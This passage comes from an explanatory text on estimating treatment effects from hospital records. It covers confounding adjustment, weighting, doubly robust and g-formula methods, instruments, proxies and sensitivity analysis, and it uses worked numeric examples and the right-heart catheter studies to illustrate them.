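The analyst then draws a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the albumin study, sorts variables into five kinds according to their arrows. The examples here are illustrative.

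| Kind of variable | Arrows | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder, such as blood pressure at the decision | Affects treatment and death | Yes |
| Effect modifier, such as a gene that makes the drug work better | Changes the size of the treatment's effect | Yes, to learn who benefits |
| Instrument, such as the doctor on duty | Affects treatment only | No |
| Mediator, such as lactate six hours later | Treatment affects it, and it affects death | No |
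| Collider, such as a later review of the case | Treatment and death both affect it | No |

Colliders are the least intuitive. Suppose a hospital reviews the case of every patient who died and every patient who received an expensive drug. The reviewed cases then include untreated patients only if they died, so a comparison limited to those cases would make even an ineffective drug appear to save lives.

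The diagram for the albumin study included confounders that the database lacked, so Doutreligne and colleagues used severity scores and other recorded variables as proxies. A clinician can check a diagram for missing confounders, but the diagram can't prove that the list is complete.

Whether a doctor ordered a test can also be a sign of severity. Doctors tend to order lactate when they suspect shock, and 4,616 of the 18,421 patients in the albumin data had no lactate result. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), a review of statistical methods, warns of substantial bias when the patient's condition determines how often staff take measurements and the analysis ignores this. Filling in missing results with an average value hides which patients were tested. The analyst can keep that information by adding a variable for whether the doctor had ordered the test before time zero.

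Some researchers now use language models for part of this work. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025), the models propose confounders so that experts don't have to check hundreds of clinical rules by hand. Some estimates stayed unstable, which the researchers took as a sign that confounders were still missing. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to propose hidden confounders and then fill in their values. This could help if the model draws on text that the analysis had not used. But if it guesses a patient's frailty from the age and blood tests already in the adjustment, the guess adds no information about that patient, and the adjustment still lacks what the doctor saw at the bedside.

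### Stratification, regression and weighting

Let Y be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Stratification divides patients into groups with the same recorded features x, finds the death rate among the treated in each group, and averages those rates using each group's share of all patients:

V(treat everyone) = Σ P(X = x) × E[Y | T = 1, X = x]

When severity is known, weighting each severity group's death rate by the group's share of the thousand patients gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19.0% with treatment and 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26.0% without it. These are the true death rates under "treat everyone" and "never treat". The method fails with many variables, because 20 yes-or-no variables make more than a million groups, most of them empty.

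Outcome regression replaces the groups with a model, μ₁(x), that predicts a patient's risk of death if treated. The analyst applies it to all n patients, including those who went untreated, and averages the predictions:

V(treat everyone) = (1/n) Σ μ₁(xᵢ)

A second model, μ₀(x), predicts the outcome without treatment, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect for a patient with features x. The analyst can instead fit one model with treatment as an input, but Gutman and colleagues caution that such a model may give the treatment almost no weight. Separate models avoid this problem, but their estimates can be noisy when the treated or untreated group is small.

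The estimated benefit also depends on the form of the model. In the thousand-patient example, an ordinary linear regression with one term for treatment and one for severity would estimate a benefit of 7.7 points for everyone, although severe patients gain 10 points and mild ones 5.

Inverse probability weighting models the doctors' decisions instead of the deaths. It gives each treated patient a weight of 1/e(x), where e(x) is the propensity score, and each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)). Mild patients had a 10% chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts as ten.

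| | Patients | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 320 | 1.25 | 400 | 160 |
| Mild, treated | 60 | 10 | 600 | 30 |
| Severe, untreated | 80 | 5 | 400 | 200 |
| Mild, untreated | 540 | 1.11 | 600 | 60 |

Both weighted groups contain 400 severe and 600 mild patients. Weighting also gives death rates of 19.0% (190 in 1,000) and 26.0% (260 in 1,000).

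When weights are large, one patient's outcome can change the estimate substantially. Suppose doctors had treated only six of the 600 mild patients, so that each counted as 100. If none of the six died, the estimated death rate for "treat everyone" would be 16%. If one died, it would be 26%, and the estimated benefit would disappear. Overlap weights avoid this by giving treated patients a weight of 1 − e(x) and untreated patients a weight of e(x), so no patient counts as more than one. In the original example, overlap weights give a benefit of 7.7 points instead of 7 because the weighted population is 54% severe. The 7.7 points are correct for that population but are not the policy value for the original thousand patients.

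Doubly robust estimation combines the two models:

V(treat everyone) = (1/n) Σ [μ₁(xᵢ) + Tᵢ × (Yᵢ − μ₁(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)]

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted risk and corrects it using the weighted prediction errors for treated patients. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 34.5% for everyone, but the propensity scores are right. The correction is then −15.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 19.0%. If the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the errors cancel within each severity group and the estimate is again 19.0%. The method needs only one of the two models to be right, but it cannot adjust for a variable missing from both. If both models omit severity, the estimate stays at 34.5%.

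These methods can disagree on real data. In the albumin study, doubly robust methods had the narrowest confidence intervals and outcome regression the widest, and some methods gave estimates outside the intervals of others. Matching patients on propensity scores gave estimates too large to be consistent with the trial results.

### Severity seen through an imperfect flag

Hospital records rarely contain severity itself. They contain signs of it, such as a blood test or a code. Suppose the thousand patients have a flag that is positive in 75% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, whether or not doctors treated them. It classifies 84% of patients correctly. The expected counts are:

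| Flag | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 246 | 96.3 (39.1%) | 114 | 35.4 (31.1%) |
| Negative | 134 | 34.7 (25.9%) | 506 | 58.6 (11.6%) |

Treated patients die more often in both rows. Averaging over the 360 flagged and 640 unflagged patients gives death rates of 30.7% with treatment and 18.6% without. Adjusting for the flag cuts the apparent harm from 19.3 points to 12.1, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. A program that learned from this table would withhold treatment from both groups.

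The remaining bias is called residual confounding. Among unflagged patients, 60% of the treated are severe cases, compared with 4% of the untreated, because doctors could see severity that the flag missed. The flag would have to be extremely accurate to remove this bias. If it correctly classified 95% of severe patients and 95% of mild ones, treatment would still appear to raise the death rate by 1.5 points. At 98% for both, treatment would appear to lower the death rate by 3.1 points, less than half the true benefit.

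The usual check for balance would not reveal the problem. After weighting, the flag is perfectly balanced, at 36% of each group, yet 73% of the treated group is severe, against 21% of the untreated group. *Association of oXiris Hemoadsorption with Inflammatory, Hemodynamic, Respiratory, and Organ Dysfunction Parameters*, a study of a blood filter for sepsis, is a typical real case. It weighted patients on age, an organ-failure score, lactate, vasopressor dose, ventilation and creatinine. The largest difference between the groups fell from 0.80 standard deviations to 0.08 or less, which is reassuring only about those six variables. Patients on the filter still had better organ-failure scores three days later, but also worse lactate.

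Severity scores are finer than a yes-or-no flag but have the same weakness, which is why mediocre scores produced so many false findings in the simulations by Sjoding and colleagues. Two patients can have the same total because one has failing kidneys and the other has failing circulation, but doctors will give a vasopressor only to the second. Adjusting for the score's components, when they are recorded, keeps that difference. The timing of the score also matters, because the widely used SOFA score for organ failure counts vasopressor treatment as a sign of failing circulation, so a score taken after the drug starts is partly a record of the treatment.

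An analyst who knows how often the flag is wrong can correct for its errors. Of the 380 treated patients, 246 are flagged. If the flag marks 75% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, then (246 − 38) / 0.65 = 320 of the treated patients are severe, which is the correct number. The same calculation gives the number of untreated severe patients and the deaths in each group, from which the analyst can calculate the true effect.

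*Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification* (2024) corrects for this kind of error in a study of heart ultrasound and 28-day mortality in patients with sepsis. The database did not record smoking status, so the researchers used a language model to infer it from the notes, then corrected for the model's errors.

This correction needs accurate error rates. If the analyst believed that the flag caught 85% of severe patients when it actually caught 75%, the corrected analysis would show 2.3 points of harm. The simple version also requires the flag to be wrong equally often in treated and untreated patients, and equally often in patients who survived and patients who died. That is doubtful, since staff tend to examine and describe treated patients more thoroughly.

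### When one dose affects the next decision

The discussion so far has covered a single treatment decision, with the patient's severity fixed beforehand. In intensive care, blood pressure depends partly on the last dose of a vasopressor and influences the next one, so it is a mediator for the earlier dose and a confounder for the later one.

Suppose doctors give a first dose to a random half of 2,000 similar patients. The dose lowers the share with low blood pressure a few hours later from 60% to 30%. Doctors then give a second dose to 80% of patients with low blood pressure and 20% of those with normal pressure.

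| First dose | Pressure afterwards | Second dose: patients (deaths) | No second dose: patients (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 240 (96) | 60 (30) |
| Yes | Normal | 140 (7) | 560 (56) |
| No | Low | 480 (192) | 120 (60) |
| No | Normal | 80 (4) | 320 (32) |

Of the patients who received both doses, 27.1% died, compared with 20.9% of those who received neither, so treatment looks harmful. Adding blood pressure to an ordinary regression doesn't solve the problem. Among patients with low pressure who had a second dose, 40% died whether or not they had the first, and death rates also match in the other combinations of blood pressure and second dose. The regression would therefore show no effect of the first dose, because it compares patients with the same blood pressure after that dose has already affected it. Leaving blood pressure out doesn't solve the problem either, because the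 second dose would then appear to nearly double the death rate among patients who had the first, from 13.9% to 27.1%.

The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, handles the two steps in order. It asks how many patients would have each blood pressure, L, after the first treatment a₁, and then what would happen to them under the second treatment a₂:

P(death under a₁, a₂) = Σ P(L = l | a₁) × P(death | a₁, l, a₂)

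The formula sums over the possible blood pressures. Giving both doses leads to a death rate of 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. Giving neither leads to a death rate of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34.0%, so treatment prevents more than half of the deaths. The formula also works for a policy that responds to the patient. If doctors skip the first dose and give the second only when pressure is low, the death rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28.0%.

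Marginal structural models reach the same answer by weighting. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the whole sequence of treatments they received, given what doctors knew at each step. For a patient with low pressure who received both doses, that probability is 0.5 × 0.8, so the weight is 2.5. With normal pressure it is 0.5 × 0.2, so the weight is 10. The 380 patients who received both doses then stand for all 2,000, with 310 weighted deaths, or 15.5%. In the weighted data, blood pressure no longer predicts who gets the second dose, so the analyst can leave it out and fit a model with the doses alone:

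P(death under a₁, a₂) = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + β₃a₁a₂

Here β₀ is 34%. The first dose alone lowers the risk by 12 percentage points and the second alone by 8. Together they lower it by 18.5 points, which is 1.5 less than the sum of their separate effects.

Reinforcement learning uses close relatives of both methods. The equation behind the AI Clinician resembles the g-formula worked backwards from the last step, with the best available treatment instead of a fixed plan. Importance sampling corresponds to the weighting. The same causal assumptions apply, but there must be overlap and no hidden confounding at every step, given the patient's history so far.

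Reinforcement learning usually adds the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant from the past. A mean pressure of 65 on a high dose of vasopressor indicates a much sicker patient than 65 without the drug. If the state leaves out the current dose, the program treats the two patients as alike.

Both approaches are harder to use on long sequences. If doctors had a 50% chance of making each recorded choice over 18 four-hour steps, a patient's weight would be 262,144. The g-formula doesn't use these weights, but it requires accurate models of how patients change at every step, and errors in those models can accumulate.

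### How far clinical notes move the estimates

Researchers have tested whether adding clinical notes, which may mention frailty or a doctor's worry about a patient, brings an estimate closer to a trial's result.

In *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records* (2022), Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues selected words that predicted both treatment and survival in Stanford cancer patients. In *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* (2025), Wyss, Yang and colleagues used notes from the year before each patient's first prescription in three comparisons of drug treatments. The table shows hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference between the treatments.

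| Comparison and outcome | Without note terms | With note terms | Trials or clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, surgery v monitoring: death (Zeng) | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Prostate cancer, surgery v radiation: death (Zeng) | 2.51 | 1.54 | About 1 |
| Lung cancer, surgery v radiation: death (Zeng) | 0.39 | 0.54 | About 1 |
| High v low dose of stomach-acid drug: bleeding (Wyss) | 1.43 | 1.38 | About 1 |
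| ACE inhibitors v beta blockers: high potassium (Wyss) | 0.99 | 0.96 | About 1 |
| Anti-inflammatories v opioids: kidney injury (Wyss) | 0.79 | 0.81 | Above 1 |

The words "bladder" and "urothelial" account for the first result. Surgeons who remove a cancerous bladder sometimes take out the prostate as well, and a pathologist then finds a small prostate tumour. These men had surgery for a more dangerous disease, which made surgery look deadly. An eligibility rule excluding patients with bladder cancer might have removed much of the same bias. The adjusted estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.21.

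The notes added far less in the study by Wyss and colleagues because adjusting for other data had already produced most of the drop in the estimate. Before any adjustment, high doses of the stomach-acid drug appeared to multiply the rate of bleeding by 2.77. Adjusting for variables that the researchers chose lowered this to 1.80, adding thousands of billing and record codes lowered it to 1.43, and adding the notes lowered it to 1.38. The final confidence interval, 0.95 to 1.97, includes 1, while the previous one started at 1.03, but such a small shift is not evidence that the notes reduced confounding. Only 175 of the 26,056 patients bled. Simple counts of words and word pairs did at least as well overall as the more complex language tools, though Wyss and colleagues did not test large language models. Zeng and colleagues started with a short list of structured variables, such as age, stage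 and tumour grade, so the notes had more to add.

An estimate moving closer to a trial's result doesn't prove that the adjustment has improved. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) points out that estimates can differ from trial results because of eligibility, treatment definitions, length of follow-up and other features of the patients studied.

### What language models can extract

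Large language models can find specific facts in notes instead of counting words. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*, a news report, describes a model that extracted the presenting signs of sepsis from the admission notes of more than 93,000 patients about as accurately as physicians. Admission notes suit this purpose because doctors write them early. The researchers left it to later work to test whether the signs improve estimates of how well antibiotics work.

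Accuracy varies widely between language models. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several with a manual review of the charts of 10,659 adults in Calgary. The smallest model found 97% of the recorded conditions on average, but only 40% of its positive answers were right. If one patient in ten has a condition, a model with those results would wrongly mark about 16% of the patients who don't have it. In the thousand-patient example, the treatment would still look harmful by about 5 points after adjusting for a severity flag with those error rates.

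Notes can also correct the record of treatment. In *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models*, Liang, Suresh and Chen (2025) used notes to find that 786 of 3,623 patients with high blood pressure (21.7%) had not taken their medication as prescribed. A program trained on the prescriptions alone would count these patients as treated.

A more ambitious system, TRIALSCOPE, uses language models to turn cancer records into structured data, then uses that data to simulate trials. Providence, the health system that helped develop it, says in *Can AI Models Transform Clinical Research?* that the team used it to replicate 11 trials in advanced lung cancer. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Issa Dahabreh and colleagues argued in an accompanying editorial that the simulations did not do enough to address unmeasured confounding.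 Extracting more facts from the records makes confounding less likely, but factors that nobody recorded can still confound the results.

### Late notes, treatment proxies and extreme weights

A discharge summary may describe how ill the patient was on arrival, but its author knows how the stay ended, and that can affect the description. Suppose a language model uses the summaries to label the thousand patients by severity, and it labels every severe case correctly but also labels the 57 mild patients who died as severe. Although only 5.7% of the labels are wrong, adjusting for them makes the treatment appear to lower the death rate by 13.5 points, nearly twice the true benefit, because most of the mislabelled patients were untreated. The labels would also predict death very well, so a researcher choosing a severity measure by predictive accuracy would be likely to choose them.

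Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, propose labeling each feature extracted from notes with four times: when the fact was true, when staff measured it, when they recorded it, and when the doctor could have known it. They exclude a feature from the main estimate if it might be a consequence of the treatment or the outcome, even if it might equally describe the patient before treatment. This strict rule will discard some real confounders. Fujita and Hattori tested the approach only on synthetic data.

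Adjusting for a note written before the treatment can still be a mistake, because the note may record the plan to treat. "Will start norepinephrine" is almost the same variable as receiving it. One of the terms Zeng and colleagues selected for lung cancer was "sponge", an item used in surgery. They suggest it reflects a history of surgery, which would be a legitimate sign of fitness. But if it came from preparations for the operation under study, adjusting for it would mean adjusting for the treatment itself.

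The number of notes can also be misleading. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, stress that a patient's underlying condition affects what staff record. In the Stanford data, prostate patients who had surgery averaged 25 notes, while those who had radiation or monitoring averaged about 54. A word may therefore be more common in one group partly because its members have more notes.

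Adding thousands of words to the propensity score model can also weaken overlap by pushing scores towards 0 and 1. Wyss and colleagues reviewed the strongest predictors of treatment and removed those with no plausible link to the outcome, but ordinary inverse probability weights still did not consistently balance the groups in any of their three comparisons. They relied on weights that give patients with extreme scores less influence, and acknowledged that the population being studied then changes with the model. Some of the differences between their estimates may therefore come from comparing different patients rather than from better or worse control for severity.

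## When the severity was never recorded

Suppose the thousand-patient records have no severity column and nothing else that hints at severity. The analyst sees 131 deaths among 380 treated patients and 94 among 620 untreated ones. Two different hospitals could have produced these numbers. In one, doctors treat mostly severe cases and the treatment saves lives, as in the original example. In the other, doctors pick patients at random and the treatment more than doubles the risk of death. Because the two hospitals' records would be identical, no test of the records can show which hospital they came from.

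da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem as two averages over a hidden factor u. With deaths as the outcome, they are:

E[Y | x, a] = Σ E[Y | x, a, u] × P(u | x, a)

E[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ E[Y | x, a, u] × P(u | x)

The first is the death rate among patients who got treatment a, which is 34.5% for the treated patients in the thousand-patient example. The second is the stratification formula from the previous section, applied to u, and it gives the true figure of 19.0%. Only the first can be calculated from records that leave out u.

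To get further, the analyst has to add an assumption from outside the data. Some methods assume that another recorded variable is informative about the hidden factor or unaffected by it. Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how strong the hidden factor is and works out which conclusions still hold within that limit.

### Right-heart catheterisation

A right-heart catheter, also called a pulmonary artery or Swan-Ganz catheter, is a thin tube that doctors pass through the right side of the heart to measure pressures and blood flow. The measurements can change treatment, but the catheter doesn't treat anything itself, and inserting it carries risks.

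Many doctors once considered the right-heart catheter too useful to withhold. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* describes an early trial that randomised only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients. Doctors kept 52 others out of the trial because they felt those patients had to have the catheter. Such judgements make trials difficult and produce confounding by indication in ordinary records.

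Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, studied 5,735 critically ill adults at five American teaching hospitals. In their first 24 hours of intensive care, 2,184 of the patients had a catheter. *Proximal Causal Inference for Marginal Counterfactual Survival Curves* (2022), a later analysis of the same data, reports that 38.0% of these 2,184 patients died within 30 days, compared with 30.6% of the others. Connors and colleagues matched patients on propensity scores and still found more deaths with the catheter (odds ratio 1.24, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.49), and no subgroup appeared to benefit.

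They also calculated how strong a missing variable would have to be to make a truly beneficial catheter look harmful. It would have to multiply both the risk of death and the chance of getting a catheter by six. Many readers would take that as strong protection against hidden confounding, given how much the study had recorded.

One of their subgroup results suggests otherwise. The relative risk of death with a catheter was highest in patients whose recorded condition gave them the best chance of surviving two months. The catheter may have harmed these patients most. But a patient who looks fairly well in the record and still gets a catheter probably worried the doctor for a reason that wasn't recorded, so unrecorded severity would also distort the comparison most in this group.

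Large trials followed. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reports on PAC-Man, which randomised 1,041 patients in 65 British intensive-care units. Neither PAC-Man nor a French trial in patients with sepsis or acute lung failure found a significant difference in deaths. *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery* reports that the large trials across critical care found no benefit and that use of the catheter fell by about 90% in several settings over 15 years.

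The trials don't prove that confounding explains all of the 1996 finding. An odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to roughly 5 extra deaths per 100 patients, which is within the margin of error of a trial the size of PAC-Man, about 6 per 100 in either direction. The trials also left out patients whose doctors insisted on a catheter. The catheter probably has little effect on survival, and sicker patients probably got it more often, but it may still do some harm.

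Reanalysing the same records with other forms of adjustment could not settle this, because methods that assume no hidden confounding share any error that comes from that assumption. *High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation* notes that several alternative estimators confirmed the 1996 result, and its own estimate of the average effect matches theirs, but it too assumes no hidden confounding.

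Results from newer records conflict. In *Pulmonary artery catheter use and in-hospital outcomes in cardiac surgery*, a pooled analysis of seven studies, the odds of death in hospital were 1.57 times as high with the catheter. *Year in Review 2025* describes a Korean study of 61,405 heart-surgery patients in which the odds of death within 30 days were 24% lower with it. Registries of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, also link the catheter to fewer deaths, but *Beyond Blood Pressure* cautions that it may only be a marker of more thorough care. Tufts University's *Pulmonary Artery Catheter in Cardiogenic Shock Trial (PACCS)* was still enrolling patients in March 2026.

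### Using the doctor's preference as an instrument

Analysts should not adjust for an instrument, such as the doctor on duty, because it affects only the choice of treatment. Comparing the patients of different doctors can still be informative, because doctors differ in how readily they use a treatment and patients often can't choose who is on duty when they arrive.

Suppose a doctor who favours the treatment is on duty when half of the thousand patients arrive, and a more reluctant doctor is on duty for the other half. Each half contains 200 severe and 300 mild cases. The first doctor treats 90% of severe and 15% of mild patients, and the second treats 70% and 5%. Together they treat 320 severe and 60 mild patients, the same as before.

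| Doctor on duty | Patients | Treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours treatment | 500 | 45% | 21.95% |
| Reluctant | 500 | 31% | 23.05% |

The two halves are equally ill, so the difference of 1.1 points in deaths must come from the difference of 14 points in treatment. The instrumental variable estimate divides one by the other:

effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0])

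Here Z is 1 for the doctor who favours treatment. The result is −7.9 points, so treatment lowers the death rate, and the analyst found this without knowing who was severely ill. It differs from the true average reduction of 7 points because it applies only to the 70 patients in each half whom one doctor would treat and the other would not. It does not measure the effect on patients whom both doctors would treat. The calculation also assumes that the reluctant doctor would treat no one whom the other doctor would leave untreated.

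The assumption that the instrument affects deaths only through treatment is hard to satisfy. A doctor who favours one treatment may also give antibiotics sooner or be more skilled. The two doctors' patients may also differ in how ill they are. If 42% of the first doctor's patients and 38% of the second's were severe cases, the estimate would change from a benefit of 7.9 points to a harm of 1.2 points. Dividing by 14% multiplies any such error by about seven.

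It also multiplies chance variation. With a thousand patients, the estimate's margin of error would be about plus or minus 37 points, and the analyst would need more than 20,000 patients to shrink it to the size of the effect. Learning a separate effect for each kind of patient would take many more.

The catheter study shows how badly this can turn out. Bhattacharya, Shaikh and Vytlacil used weekend admission as an instrument to calculate a range for the catheter's effect. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2008), in *Using Selection on Observed Variables to Assess Bias from Unobservables*, used the same instrument in a standard estimate, which implied that the catheter raised the 90-day death rate by 65 percentage points, with a standard error of 30. They called this implausible and doubted that weekend admission affected catheter use strongly enough. They also pointed out that medical researchers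 disagree about whether weekend admission affects survival in other ways.

### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the hidden factor can. If treated and untreated patients still differ on this outcome after adjustment, the adjustment has not removed all the other differences between the groups.

Influenza vaccination in older people is a well-known example. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) compared deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the influenza season, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented influenza deaths. Vaccinated people died at about 0.39 times the rate of unvaccinated people in that period, and at 0.56 times the rate during the season. The vaccinated group was evidently healthier to begin with, which is the confounding by contraindication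 that affects many preventive drugs.

In the thousand-patient records, the analyst could check for unrecorded severity by comparing how often treated and untreated patients had some event before treatment, such as collapsing at home. If 30% of severe and 5% of mild patients had collapsed, the rate would be 26% among treated patients and 8% among untreated ones. Treatment can't cause an earlier collapse, so the difference shows that the treated patients were sicker to begin with. The analyst should then adjust for the collapse as well.

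A negative control can reveal confounding, but a reassuring result doesn't rule it out. Suppose an analyst studying vasopressors finds no difference between the groups in earlier hip fractures. This suggests that the groups are similarly frail, but it doesn't show much about how fast their blood pressure was falling when the doctor decided on treatment. The control has to share the cause of confounding that matters, and establishing that requires knowledge of the ward. When a control does show a difference, such as an 18-point gap in earlier collapses, the analyst can't convert it into a number of deaths without further assumptions.

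### Two proxies for one hidden factor

Proximal inference makes such assumptions and uses two proxies to remove the bias instead of just detecting it. The outcome-side proxy, W, reflects the hidden factor but neither affects the treatment decision nor is affected by it. The treatment-side proxy, Z, also reflects the hidden factor and may affect the decision, but it has no direct effect on W or the outcome.

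For example, W could be a blood test taken on arrival whose result came back only after the doctor had decided on treatment, and Z could be whether the ambulance crew radioed ahead that the patient looked very ill. Suppose both depend only on severity. The test is positive in 75% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, and crews radio ahead for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Positive test | Deaths |
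|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, warning | 268 | 72.1% | 38.4% |
| Treated, no warning | 112 | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Untreated, warning | 172 | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Untreated, no warning | 448 | 12.3% | 11.4% |

Among treated patients, the group with more positive tests also has more deaths, and the death rate rises by 0.54 points for each extra percentage point of positive tests. At that slope, moving from 47.1% positive tests down to 36%, the share among all thousand patients, lowers the death rate from 25.0% to 19.0%, which is the true figure for treating everyone. Among untreated patients the slope is 0.62, and moving from 34.2% up to 36% raises the death rate from 24.9% to 26.0%, the true figure for treating no one. Adjusting for the test alone would fail, because the test is the same imperfect flag that left 12.1 points of apparent harm in the previous section. The second proxy shows how the test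 result relates to the risk of death within each treatment group.

The general method looks for a "bridge function" h, a score calculated from W that has the same average as the outcome at every value of Z:

E[Y | Z, a, x] = E[h(W, a, x) | Z, a, x]

Averaging h(W, 1, X) over all patients then gives the policy value of treating everyone. The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden factor, a condition statisticians call completeness. Two yes-or-no proxies are enough if severity has two levels, but generally not if it has three.

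Even small violations can change the estimate substantially. If a warning from the ambulance also brings a senior nurse to the bedside, and this lowers the risk of death by 3 points whatever the doctor decides, the estimated benefit of treatment falls from 7 points to 2.4.

Researchers have applied the proximal method to the catheter data many times. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), ordinary regression estimated that the catheter reduced survival over the first 30 days by 1.25 days. The proximal method estimated a reduction of 1.80 days, which is further from the trial results. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) and *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) also found much larger effects than the standard doubly robust method. The 2025 paper estimated losses between 1.31 and 1.81 days for ten choices of proxy, and every confidence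 interval excluded zero. *Design-Assisted Regression* (2026) estimated a smaller loss of 0.96 days, but its proxy adjustment also moved the estimate towards harm.

*Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data* (2024) instead found a smaller effect with the proximal method. Weighting on the propensity score gave a 30-day risk of death 1.18 times as high with the catheter as without it, and the proximal method reduced this to 1.05 times (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08).

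The agreement among most of these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because they use the same patients and much the same proxies. The proxies are blood measurements from the first day, such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity. The argument for using them is that each is a noisy measure of the patient's underlying condition. But doctors can see these results too, and a result that influences the decision to insert a catheter cannot serve as an outcome-side proxy. Acidity or lack of oxygen may also contribute directly to death, which would disqualify it as a treatment-side proxy.

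The 2020 introduction treated its four candidates as equally suitable for either role and used an algorithm to assign them. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* argues that this choice must be based on reliable knowledge of the subject. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) relaxes the requirement by assuming only that a stated number of eight candidate treatment-side proxies are valid, without specifying which ones. This helps if a few are invalid, but not if doctors could see all of them and all affect survival. The proximal estimates could still be right for the patients in the 1996 study, who differed from those in the trials, but they aren't strong evidence against the trials.

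### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis began with a dispute about smoking. Some statisticians suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. As *Assessing the Sensitivity of Regression Results* recounts, Jerome Cornfield proved that to explain a relative risk of r, a hidden factor must be at least r times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Smokers had about ten times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so the gene would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers.

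The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, extends this idea. Let A be how many times as common the hidden factor is among treated patients, and B how many times it multiplies the risk of death. The largest factor by which it can inflate a risk ratio is:

A × B / (A + B − 1)

Setting A and B equal and solving for the value that explains the whole of an observed risk ratio RR gives:

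E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR. In the thousand-patient example, the crude risk ratio is 34.5% / 15.2% = 2.27, so the E-value is about 4.0. A hidden factor would have to be about four times as common among treated patients and quadruple the risk of death to explain away the apparent harm. An analyst might well call the finding robust on that basis.

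The treatment's apparent harm is still false. Severity is about 6.5 times as common among treated patients (84% against 13%), and it multiplies the risk of death by five without treatment and by eight with it. According to the formula, a factor that strong can multiply a risk ratio by up to 3.9, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.59, and it is actually 0.73. An E-value of 4 would be reassuring in a study of a food or a household chemical, where few hidden factors are that strong. But strong confounding is normal in a hospital, because severity is both the main reason for treatment and the main cause of death.

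The catheter result looks much weaker by this measure. When deaths are common, VanderWeele and Ding suggest taking the square root of an odds ratio to approximate a risk ratio. For 1.24 this gives 1.11 and an E-value of about 1.5. The E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval is only 1.14. These figures are far below sixfold partly because Connors and colleagues asked what could disguise a real benefit as harm, whereas the E-value is the minimum strength of confounding that could reduce the association to nothing, assuming the hidden factor is as common as it needs to be. An unfavourable impression that the doctor never recorded could easily be 1.5 times as common in patients who got a catheter.

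Altonji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, using 4,572 of the same patients. Their model includes a correlation between the unrecorded reasons for inserting a catheter and the unrecorded causes of death. With the correlation at zero, the catheter appeared to raise the 90-day death rate by 7.4 percentage points. At 0.1 the apparent increase was 2.1 points, and at 0.2 the catheter appeared to lower the rate by 3.3 points. A correlation of about 0.15 was enough to explain all the apparent harm.

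To judge whether 0.15 is plausible, they compared it with the confounding from factors the study had recorded. If unrecorded factors had influenced the choice of catheter as strongly as recorded ones, relative to their influence on death, ρ would have been 0.165 and the catheter would have had almost no effect. They thought the true figure was probably lower, because hospitals record what they consider important and many later causes of death, such as new infections, were unknown when the doctor decided. They concluded that the data could not support strong claims either way. *Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients* uses the 1996 study to work out how a missing variable would change the confidence interval as well as the estimate.

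### Putting bounds on the policy value

The E-value judges one association. To compare policies, an analyst needs a range for each policy value. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, obtains one by limiting how far the hidden factor can change the odds of treatment. If e(x) is the propensity score from the records and e(x, u) is the true probability of treatment once the hidden factor is known, the model assumes:

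1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

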